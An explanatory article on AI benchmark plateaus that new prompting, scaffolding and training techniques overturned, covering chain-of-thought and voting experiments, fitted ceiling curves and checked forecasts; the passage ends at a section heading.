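# Apparent AI capability plateaus overturned by new prompting, scaffolding or training techniques

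## What counts as a plateau, and what a fitted ceiling says

Researchers track the abilities of AI language models mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Benchmark scores often rise for a while and then level off as models get larger, as people put more effort into using them, or as time passes. A plateau is the stretch where scores barely rise or stop rising.

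Some plateaus have lasted, but others ended abruptly when somebody found a better way to prompt, equip or train a model, and people who had taken the plateau for a limit were wrong. Forecasters who extend a flat line into the future can therefore underestimate progress, and safety evaluators who use it to judge what a model cannot do can underestimate the model.

### Flat near the top and flat near the bottom

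The best models now score above 90% on MMLU. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates one model from another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold for saturation at 90%. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Saturation seems to be the reason, though a company may also drop a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering.

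A plateau at a low score is different. If the five best models all score near 12%, most of the test is still unsolved, and the open question is why none scores higher. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stagnation" for cases where the top models' scores are statistically alike but below the test's ceiling. It adds that such a test may start to separate models again after a change in method, such as a shift to models with tools.

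Leaderboard numbers can hide the difference. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 benchmarks with an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise in their scores. The index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. On a test of 400 questions where the top five models score between 86% and 90%, the index is about 0.86, which counts as high. It would also be about 0.86 if the same models scored between 10% and 14%, because the noise formula gives the same value for a score of 10% as for one of 90%. The study's main count, 29 of 60 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, is therefore a count of benchmarks on which the top models score close together, whether those scores are high or low.

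### Getting the best out of a trained model

A low score can also result from poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer would give it a command line and several tries before concluding that it cannot. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that evaluators who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate both the model and what a skilled, malicious user could do with it.

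The techniques fall into three families:

- Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.
- Scaffolding changes the software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. One example is a program that lets the model run the code it has written, read the error message and try again.
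- Training changes the model itself, as when a developer trains it further on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts.

Prompting and scaffolding do not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A jump in score after a new prompt therefore cannot come from additional training.

The most important product of the training family is the reasoning model, which is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem many times and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example of a reasoning model. In the mathematics experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained could use up to 12,288 tokens (word fragments) for thinking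 and another 2,048 for the solution. This kind of training initially added little computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, used 3.75% as much computation as the model's initial training.

Ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten on a quiz, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts both into computation. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains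 above 5. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and did not put much confidence in any single figure. They also point out that a technique often helps in only one domain, while more training compute tends to help in many. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with history questions.

Another way to raise a score is to give the model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, 2024). With p at 5% and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over all its problems.

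Nobody knows p exactly, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the measured success rate into the formula gives too low an estimate. If a model succeeds once in ten recorded tries, the formula gives a pass@5 of 41%. The better estimate is the share of all possible groups of five tries that contain the success, which is 50%. Either way, pass@k counts a solution that a user without an answer key might never have picked out from the failures.

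### The curve and its ceiling

An elicitation-effort curve plots score against elicitation effort, which may be measured in tokens, attempts, engineering hours or hours of running time. Some units are hard to compare across models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) uses each model's own reasoning settings, from "none" to "max", and "high" on one model need not match "high" on another.

Curves like these usually rise fast and then bend over. A common way to describe the bend is a saturating function:

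score = L / (1 + (m/E)^b)

E is the effort, and L is the fitted ceiling, the level that the score approaches as effort grows without limit. The effort at which the score reaches half of L is m, because when E equals m, the fraction m/E is 1 and the denominator is 2, whatever the value of b. The exponent b sets the steepness, with a larger b concentrating most of the climb in a narrower range of effort.

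*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, is a set of 134 long tasks, including software projects, mathematical proofs and games. A model works on each task for 12 hours while the researchers record its best score so far. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the values L = 55, m = 0.8 hours and b = 1 come close to the measured averages. These round numbers are a rough hand fit, not ByteDance's own parameters.

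| Hours (E) | Calculation | Score from the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 / (1 + 0.8/2) = 55 / 1.4 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 55 / (1 + 0.8/4) = 55 / 1.2 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 12 | 55 / (1 + 0.8/12) = 55 / 1.067 | 51.6 | 51.3 |

With b at 1, each doubling of the hours roughly halves the distance to the ceiling. By the formula, the score is 9.2 points below the ceiling at 4 hours, 5.0 at 8 hours and 2.6 at 16. Somebody watching the run would see the score almost stop rising in the low fifties and might well conclude that it can't go above 55. The exponent strongly affects how quickly the score approaches the ceiling. If b were 0.5, with the same ceiling and the same m, the score after 12 hours would be only 43.7, still 11.3 points below the ceiling.

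The function describes an unchanging process well. For all five models they tested, the ByteDance researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of the model's average curve and predicted the rest to within about a point. Khatri and colleagues use the same function for reinforcement learning, with training compute as the effort and an extra term for the starting score.

The smoothness comes from averaging. On individual tasks, the ByteDance team saw long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional declines. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a published gravitational-wave signal from detector data. After its broad edits to the signal processing stopped improving the score, feedback on the score's separate parts showed that the weakest was the motion of the two source objects. Within about an hour, the agent raised that part from 64.2 to 89.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved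 the best score by at least 0.1 points, so an hour without progress in a run like this is weak evidence of a limit.

The ceiling L is also less certain than the curve's close fit suggests, because several other S-shaped functions matched the EdgeBench averages almost as well, each with its own ceiling.

### Four causes of a flat curve

When the points stop rising, the cause may lie in the technique, the model, the budget or the test.

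If the technique is causing the plateau, more effort with the same technique adds little, but a different technique raises the score at equal effort. ByteDance compared two ways of using the same 12 hours per task, with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 17 tasks. Six two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best result kept, scored 36.1. One continuous run, in which the model could build on its own files and feedback, scored 43.0.

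When the limit is in the model instead, the score hardly moves under any prompt or scaffold that people try, but rises when they put another model into the same set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.1 points on EdgeBench between the tenth and twelfth hours and finished at 31.0, while Opus 4.8 finished at 51.3 in the same scaffold. The comparison is imperfect because Opus had a context window of 1 million tokens and DeepSeek's model had one of 200,000. But on a subset of 42 tasks, the larger window added only 4.4 points to Opus's final score, so most of the 20-point gap is probably due to the models. This does not show that DeepSeek's model had reached its own limit, since ByteDance ran it in only one scaffold.

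If the budget is too small, the curve is still rising at its last point, or many runs hit the time or token limit before the model has finished. An evaluator who stopped Opus after two hours would have reported 39.0 and missed another 12 points. Low token use can also obscure what AI can do in studies of ordinary use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which found no speed-up, lists the few thousand tokens used in a typical session as one factor that may have limited the AI's performance.

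If the test is at fault, very different models get stuck at about the same score and fail the same items. This can happen when the scoring rejects correct answers, a fault OpenAI reported in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

These causes can act together, and the fitted function has no separate term for any of them. It takes in scores and effort and returns one number for the ceiling. EdgeBench describes that number as the score attainable "over the fitted regime", which is not necessarily an absolute upper bound.

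Suppose a test has ten problems, and a model with a given prompt has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of five of them and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 about 33% and its pass@50 just under 50%. After that the curve is flat, and any sensible fit will put L at about 50%. A new prompt then gives the same model a 2% chance per attempt on each of the other five problems, so the curve approaches 100% with enough attempts. The earlier fit was still a good one for the prompt that produced the data, and neither the problems nor the model has changed. When a curve fitted to real scores levels off at some L, that L may therefore describe only the technique in use when the data were gathered, rather than a limit of the task or the model.

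## Forecasts checked against results

Several researchers have extrapolated trends in benchmark scores and published numerical forecasts, which can be checked against results. Few of them named a ceiling. More often they expected scores to keep rising, but so slowly that a good score would require an impractically large model or many more years.

### Grade-school arithmetic and 10^16 parameters

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, took OpenAI's GPT-3 in several sizes, up to 175 billion parameters (another name for weights), and fine-tuned it. That means they trained the finished models further, here on worked solutions to 7,500 of the problems. To estimate how large a model would have to be to solve 80% of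 the rest, they assumed a log-linear trend:

score = a + c × log10(N)

N is the number of parameters, a sets the height of the line, and c is the number of percentage points gained each time the model becomes ten times larger. On this trend, a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6%, so a line from there to 80% gains roughly 9.5 points per tenfold increase. They called the extrapolation naive, and the trend can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at a little over 10^18 parameters. They used it to argue for methods that improve results faster than increasing model size does, and proposed one such method.

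They trained a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. They first fine-tuned a generator and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained the verifier to predict the label. On each test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and they took the one the verifier scored highest. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so the verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. If a verifier only reduces the required model size by a factor of 30, reaching 80% would still take a model nearly 2,000 times larger than GPT-3.

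Scores also peaked as Cobbe and colleagues gave the 6-billion-parameter verifier more solutions to choose from, rising up to 400 solutions per problem and then starting to fall. They attributed the fall to a larger pool being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. This peak occurred when only the top-ranked solution counted. They got higher scores by letting several highly ranked solutions vote on the answer, about 30 of them when the pool held 3,200.

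The earliest published score above 80% appears to date from June 2022, less than a year after the estimate. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose size they did not know, without fine-tuning it. With chain-of-thought prompting and one answer per problem, it scored 55.3%. Taking the most common of 100 answers gave 76.7%, and spreading the 100 answers over five different prompts gave 80.0%. Weighting the votes by a verifier's estimates raised the score to 82.3% (83.2% in the paper's abstract). Using a verifier without voting gave 65.9% on the same model, so most of the gain came from the votes.

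However, the model must also account for part of the forecast error. When Li and colleagues applied the whole recipe to the original GPT-3, again without fine-tuning it, the score rose from 8.7% to 30.9%. The recipe added 22 points to GPT-3's score and 27 to code-davinci-002's. Those 27 points are a little over a third of the gap between GPT-3's 8.7% without the recipe and code-davinci-002's 82.3% with it. The rest is the difference between the two models' single answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that difference came from size and how much from training, because the size of code-davinci-002 isn't public, but size alone is an unlikely explanation. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was only about three times as large as GPT-3 and reached 74.4% with voting.

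### Competition mathematics and 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) made the same kind of estimate for MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. In a small human trial, a university student who dislikes mathematics solved 8 of 20 problems, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. Even after extra training on mathematics, GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored only 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9% in four sizes from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

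Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, on a log-linear trend, 40% would need around 10^35 parameters. The sum is easy to reconstruct:

- A 15-fold increase in size is 1.18 tenfold increases, and it brought 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points per tenfold increase.
- From 6.9% to 40% is 33.1 points, which at that rate takes about 26 tenfold increases.
- Starting from 1.5 × 10^9 parameters, that leads to about 10^35.

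The extrapolation over 26 orders of magnitude therefore rested on four scores within 1.5 points of one another. A line from the second-smallest model to the largest gives a gain of 1.0 point per tenfold increase in parameters, which raises the estimate to about 10^42 parameters. GPT-3 did not help settle the slope. It had not had the same extra training, and its 175-billion-parameter version scored 5.2%, less than the smallest GPT-2.

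The estimate was conditional, and Hendrycks and colleagues correctly concluded that strong results would need new algorithms rather than just larger models. Their experiments gave mixed hints about where the gains would come from. After pretraining on mathematical exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not seen the exercises. But when the largest GPT-2 had to write out a solution before its answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes caused errors in later steps. In 2021, this result on MATH would have been reasonable grounds for dismissing step-by-step solutions.

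A year later, step-by-step solutions were part of the system that broke the trend. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) built Minerva by training PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers, cleaned so as to keep the formulas intact. At test time Minerva wrote out its reasoning. In the best set-up it answered each problem 64 or 256 times, and only the most common answer counted.

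| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The middle model, with about 60 billion parameters, scored above 40%. In the largest model, the extra training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. The mathematical data was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training corpus, according to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, Burns and colleagues, 2022), so the improvement was not simply due to much more training.

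Size still mattered, since the largest Minerva scored about twice as high as the smallest. Even without either technique, PaLM's scores rose faster with size than GPT-2's had. A straight line through the results for PaLM's smallest and largest models reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, which is still impractically large but sixteen orders of magnitude below the earlier figure. The exponent in such an estimate depends so heavily on which models are included in the fit that it is hard to conclude more than that the number is very large. Minerva's answers were graded only on the final result, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counted in full.

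### Forecasters who were paid to be right

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the MATH researchers at Berkeley, commissioned predictions for four benchmarks from professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for 30 June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3%, from Minerva, and about 68%, both in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on one that tests image recognition with deliberately altered pictures.

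These forecasters had not predicted a ceiling for MATH either. They expected a score of about 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold at the time. Minerva came within two points of that forecast three years early. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress had been much faster than predicted.

New techniques account for the entire first-year miss on MATH, because PaLM without the extra training and the voting scored 8.8%, below the forecast of 12.7%. Timing also affected the size of the miss. Google released the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due, and the best earlier published score that Lewkowycz and colleagues listed was 6.9%, so the forecast would have looked too high a day earlier.

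Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, but this probably explains little of the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction without that limit. 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for MATH in 2026.

Steinhardt made his own forecast for the second year. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's results, he and his colleagues listed possible ways to improve on them, such as more mathematical data, a larger model or a better method than majority voting, and estimated how many points each would add. The MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. In his review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt rates the reasoning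 behind the MATH forecast as good but not great. The new score came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned partly on its own step-by-step solutions, after its developers removed those with wrong answers. He credited training on these solutions with about 8 points. He had expected better use of step-by-step reasoning, but through prompting and sampling rather than training, and he had forgotten that the next large model would also be trained on more general data.

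A forecast can be right under a question's rules and still be well below what people can get out of the models. The same GPT-4 work included a verifier that added about 10 points, but it was trained on data that the rules did not allow. Within weeks of the closing date, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, which did not count because the benchmark's designers assumed that nobody would have a calculator.

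Forecast accuracy seems to have depended mostly on knowing about Minerva. In the first round of a large forecasting tournament in the summer of 2022, generalists with strong track records, who had not foreseen Minerva, put the 95th percentile of their forecast for the 2024 MATH score at 55%. The June 2023 score easily passed that level. The AI specialists did better, though some may have seen Minerva's result by the time they answered. Steinhardt's two good forecasts are too few to establish that listing possible techniques works better than extrapolating a trend, but his list did include most of what happened.

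### Separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

All the forecasts so far give one number for "the best model", regardless of how much effort people put into using it, but Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave two. They predicted how well AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) would do in January 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), Cybench (security competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts).

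They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Then they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from that rating to the benchmark score. For the low-elicitation forecast, they used 17 models in a plain scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best scores on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their plain scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They predicted scores for this benchmark of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

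Pimpale and colleagues set the ceilings of their sigmoids in advance at the highest possible score, which is 100% for the first two benchmarks and 1.67 for RE-Bench. They used the data only to estimate how fast each curve would climb towards its ceiling.

AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the same benchmarks around the turn of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, helped score the survey a year later, and the results can also be used to check the high-elicitation forecasts.

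| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

No one seems to have run the plain scaffold on late-2025 models, so the low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench (54% and 55%) remain unchecked. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only results from METR, an evaluation group that had put little effort into elicitation, and they warned that their forecast of 0.73 might be too low. They expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, a year later than they did, although the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The 1.13 in the table covers only five of the seven tasks, so the comparison is loose.

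Reasoning models are the obvious candidate to explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their forecasts almost entirely to earlier models, and wrote that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they predicted, even with high elicitation. The survey respondents were better placed because OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while they were answering. It raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for RE-Bench was also nearly exact.

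On Cybench, however, the respondents were 20 points too low even though they knew about o3, so the new technique can't fully explain their error. Epoch AI found that some of them had not looked at the existing trend and that others thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. The error in the fitted forecast may have another source. Pimpale and colleagues noted that few people had tried hard to elicit Cybench performance, so their "high" curve rested on scores that were not especially high. Someone would have to run the old models in the new scaffolds to determine how much of the 16-point miss came from reasoning training and how much from better scaffolds. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on older models, the typical error was 9.5 points, but over periods as short as two months.

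SWE-bench Verified scores, by contrast, came in below the forecast. Some respondents had reasoned that scores would climb the steep part of an S-curve and then saturate at around 90%, which was the closest the survey came to forecasting a ceiling. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, since it estimated that 5% to 10% of questions had errors and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. OpenAI later reported that correct solutions were being rejected, which makes Epoch's conclusion less certain. Either way, there was no unexpected gain for a new technique to explain.

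### Predictions that reach into 2026

People who expect very fast progress can also be wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described an extremely rapid run-up to superhuman AI. A grading of its predictions for 2025 found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of the essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. As of mid-2026, it rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. These ratings are one person's verdicts on broad claims and are much harder to check than a benchmark score.

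How fast progress appears can also depend on the benchmark. In early 2026, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued for raising the 65% figure, citing OpenAI's own tests of two successive models. Progress looked close to a plateau on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer use, the score rose from 47.3% to 75.0%.

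## Prompting experiments on unchanged models

In most of the forecasting episodes, the model and the technique changed together, so it was hard to tell how much each had contributed. In 2022, several research groups, most of them at Google, kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt or how they drew answers from the model. Those models are now several generations old, and similar prompts do much less for today's reasoning models, which write out their steps anyway. The results matter as history because they showed that scores that had hardly risen with model size could jump without further training.

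### Eight worked examples

Researchers at the time usually tested a large model by putting a few solved examples before each question. The examples gave only questions and answers, and the model had to answer the new question straight away. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this standard prompting. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose only slightly as models grew. Google's LaMDA scored 2.6% with 0.4 billion parameters and 6.5% with 137 billion.

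They then added the working to each example. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard version gives only the answer, 11. The new version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight examples like this, did not tune the wording, and used the same eight on four of their five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, direct answers | GSM8K, worked steps |
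|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

With eight worked examples, the largest PaLM model scored slightly higher than the 55% achieved by the fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. When a program redid the calculations in PaLM's solutions, PaLM's score rose to 58.6%.

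An extrapolation from the direct-answer column could be far off. Between 8 and 540 billion parameters, PaLM gained 13 points, or about 7.1 per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need about 10^17 parameters to reach 56.9%, which the 540-billion-parameter model reached with a longer prompt.

Small models did not benefit. Wei and colleagues write that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM also tripled its score. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with worked steps, because they wrote fluent but illogical solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same thing with GPT-2 a year earlier.

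The effect also depended on the task. On one-step arithmetic problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt. On a set of commonsense questions, it gained less than 2 points, and GPT-3 lost 6.

### Which part of the prompt does the work

To find out why the steps help, Wei and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a method to see whether the rest still works. The largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with full steps. They ran the same ablations on PaLM and got similar results.

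When the examples in the prompt contained only an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K, so the equation alone does not explain the gain from writing out full steps. Equations did help on an easier collection of word problems, raising the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for full steps. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to turn directly into an equation.

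A longer answer also gives the model more computation, since it does a fixed amount of work for each token. The researchers tested this by replacing the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The score was 6.4%, so extra tokens are not enough by themselves. This ablation is less conclusive than the others, because nothing in LaMDA's training had taught it to use dots for anything, and a full written solution is longer than its equation. (There are also mathematical proofs that intermediate steps extend what a model of fixed depth can compute.)

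The steps might also help by activating relevant knowledge from training. In that case, they should help even when they come after the answer. LaMDA scored 6.1% with the order reversed, so the model has to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them.

The exact wording of the steps had a smaller effect on these problems. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight questions and got 15.5% and 17.6%, and a deliberately terse version got 11.1%. On a task of judging whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the steps.

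### One added sentence

Eight worked solutions might teach the model a method, so the prompt could be supplying some of the ability. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and took its continuation as the answer.

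Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. The sentence contains no arithmetic and no hint about any particular problem, so it can hardly have taught the model to solve them. Prompting the same model with eight worked solutions instead gave higher scores, 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith. As with worked solutions, the effect of the added sentence depended on model size. Scores stayed mostly flat as models grew when they did not write out steps, but rose steeply for the larger models when they did.

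Kojima and colleagues compared 16 added sentences on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, nearly as well as the best one, while "Let's think" scored 57.5% and "The answer is after the proof" 45.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no added sentence. Choosing the best of 16 sentences by their scores on the test itself slightly inflates the top score, but could hardly explain its 61-point lead over no added sentence. A researcher who had tried only "Let's think" or "The answer is after the proof" would have underestimated the model by 20 or 30 points without any reason to suspect it.

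Some apparent gains came only from how the prompt asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far worse than guessing. When the prompt for the final answer was the plainer "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the added sentence and 52.3% with it. On MultiArith, the same change raised the score without the sentence only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the large gain there is real.

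### Letting the answers vote

Wei's and Kojima's groups had models write one solution per problem by always choosing the most probable next token. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write 40 solutions, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and kept only the most common final answer. They named this method self-consistency. Lewkowycz and colleagues later chose Minerva's answers the same way.

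In one example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's single solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of the sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, using different steps.

Suppose that 40% of PaLM's solutions to this problem end in the right answer, 25, while 20% end in 40 and the rest are scattered among other numbers. A single solution is then wrong more often than right. But among 40 solutions, about 16 will give 25 and about 8 will give 40, so 25 usually wins the vote. If the two percentages were swapped, voting would usually pick the wrong answer. As the number of votes grows, the score therefore approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one, and plateaus there. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 solutions were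 enough for most of the gain.

On GSM8K, the vote added about 18 points for both PaLM and code-davinci-002, but much less for weak models. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and stayed at zero on a task of joining the last letters of four words.

On some tasks, written steps seemed to lower accuracy until they were combined with voting. On e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with written steps, and 88.4% with written steps and voting.

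The results for the largest PaLM on GSM8K can be compared. The single-answer scores for prompts without examples come from Kojima and colleagues, and the rest come from Wei and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues.

| Examples in the prompt | Written steps | Solutions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1 | 12.5% |
| Eight | No | 1 | 17.9% |
| None | Yes | 1 | 43.0% |
| Eight | Yes | 1 | 56.9% |
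| None | Yes | 40 | 69.2% |
| Eight | Yes | 40 | 74.4% |

PaLM's weights were the same in every row, so the model already had whatever it needed to solve three-quarters of the problems when it scored 12.5%. The low score reflected how people had prompted it. Because reasoning steps and voting add computation, it is reasonable to say the ability belongs to the whole procedure rather than to the model alone, especially with voting. But the low score still wasn't a limit on what people could do with the model, since anyone with access to it could have run the procedure.

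This kind of experiment can't show how much more PaLM could have done, because when a prompt fails, either the model lacks the ability or nobody has found the right prompt yet. Wei and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Despite their best attempts, two of them could not write worked examples that got the model to solve the task, but a third wrote some that got it to solve the task perfectly. Without the third person, they might have concluded that the model couldn't reverse lists. They call performance under standard prompting a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and 74.4% is a lower bound for the same reason. They also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and found that 46% were right apart from a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. This suggests there was room for improvement but doesn't measure how much.

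### BIG-Bench Hard

All this evidence comes from a few kinds of problem, mostly arithmetic. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) tried the method on a broader set in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. They picked 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, and named them BIG-Bench Hard. No language model in earlier evaluations had beaten the average human rater on any of the 23, so they would have seemed beyond the ability of language models to a reader of those results. The selection left out some tasks that the researchers considered extremely difficult.

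The earlier evaluations asked for direct answers. When the examples in the prompt included worked steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and code-davinci-002 on 17. On several tasks, performance stayed flat across model sizes with direct answers, but with written steps it rose once the models were large enough. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the standard test substantially underestimated the models.

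The average rater is a modest standard, since a careful person can do much better on many of these tasks. The researchers also chose tasks on which direct answers had failed, so beating the average rater on 17 out of 23 is weak evidence of how often written steps would help on tasks in general. On the other six tasks, even the best model did not beat the average rater.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

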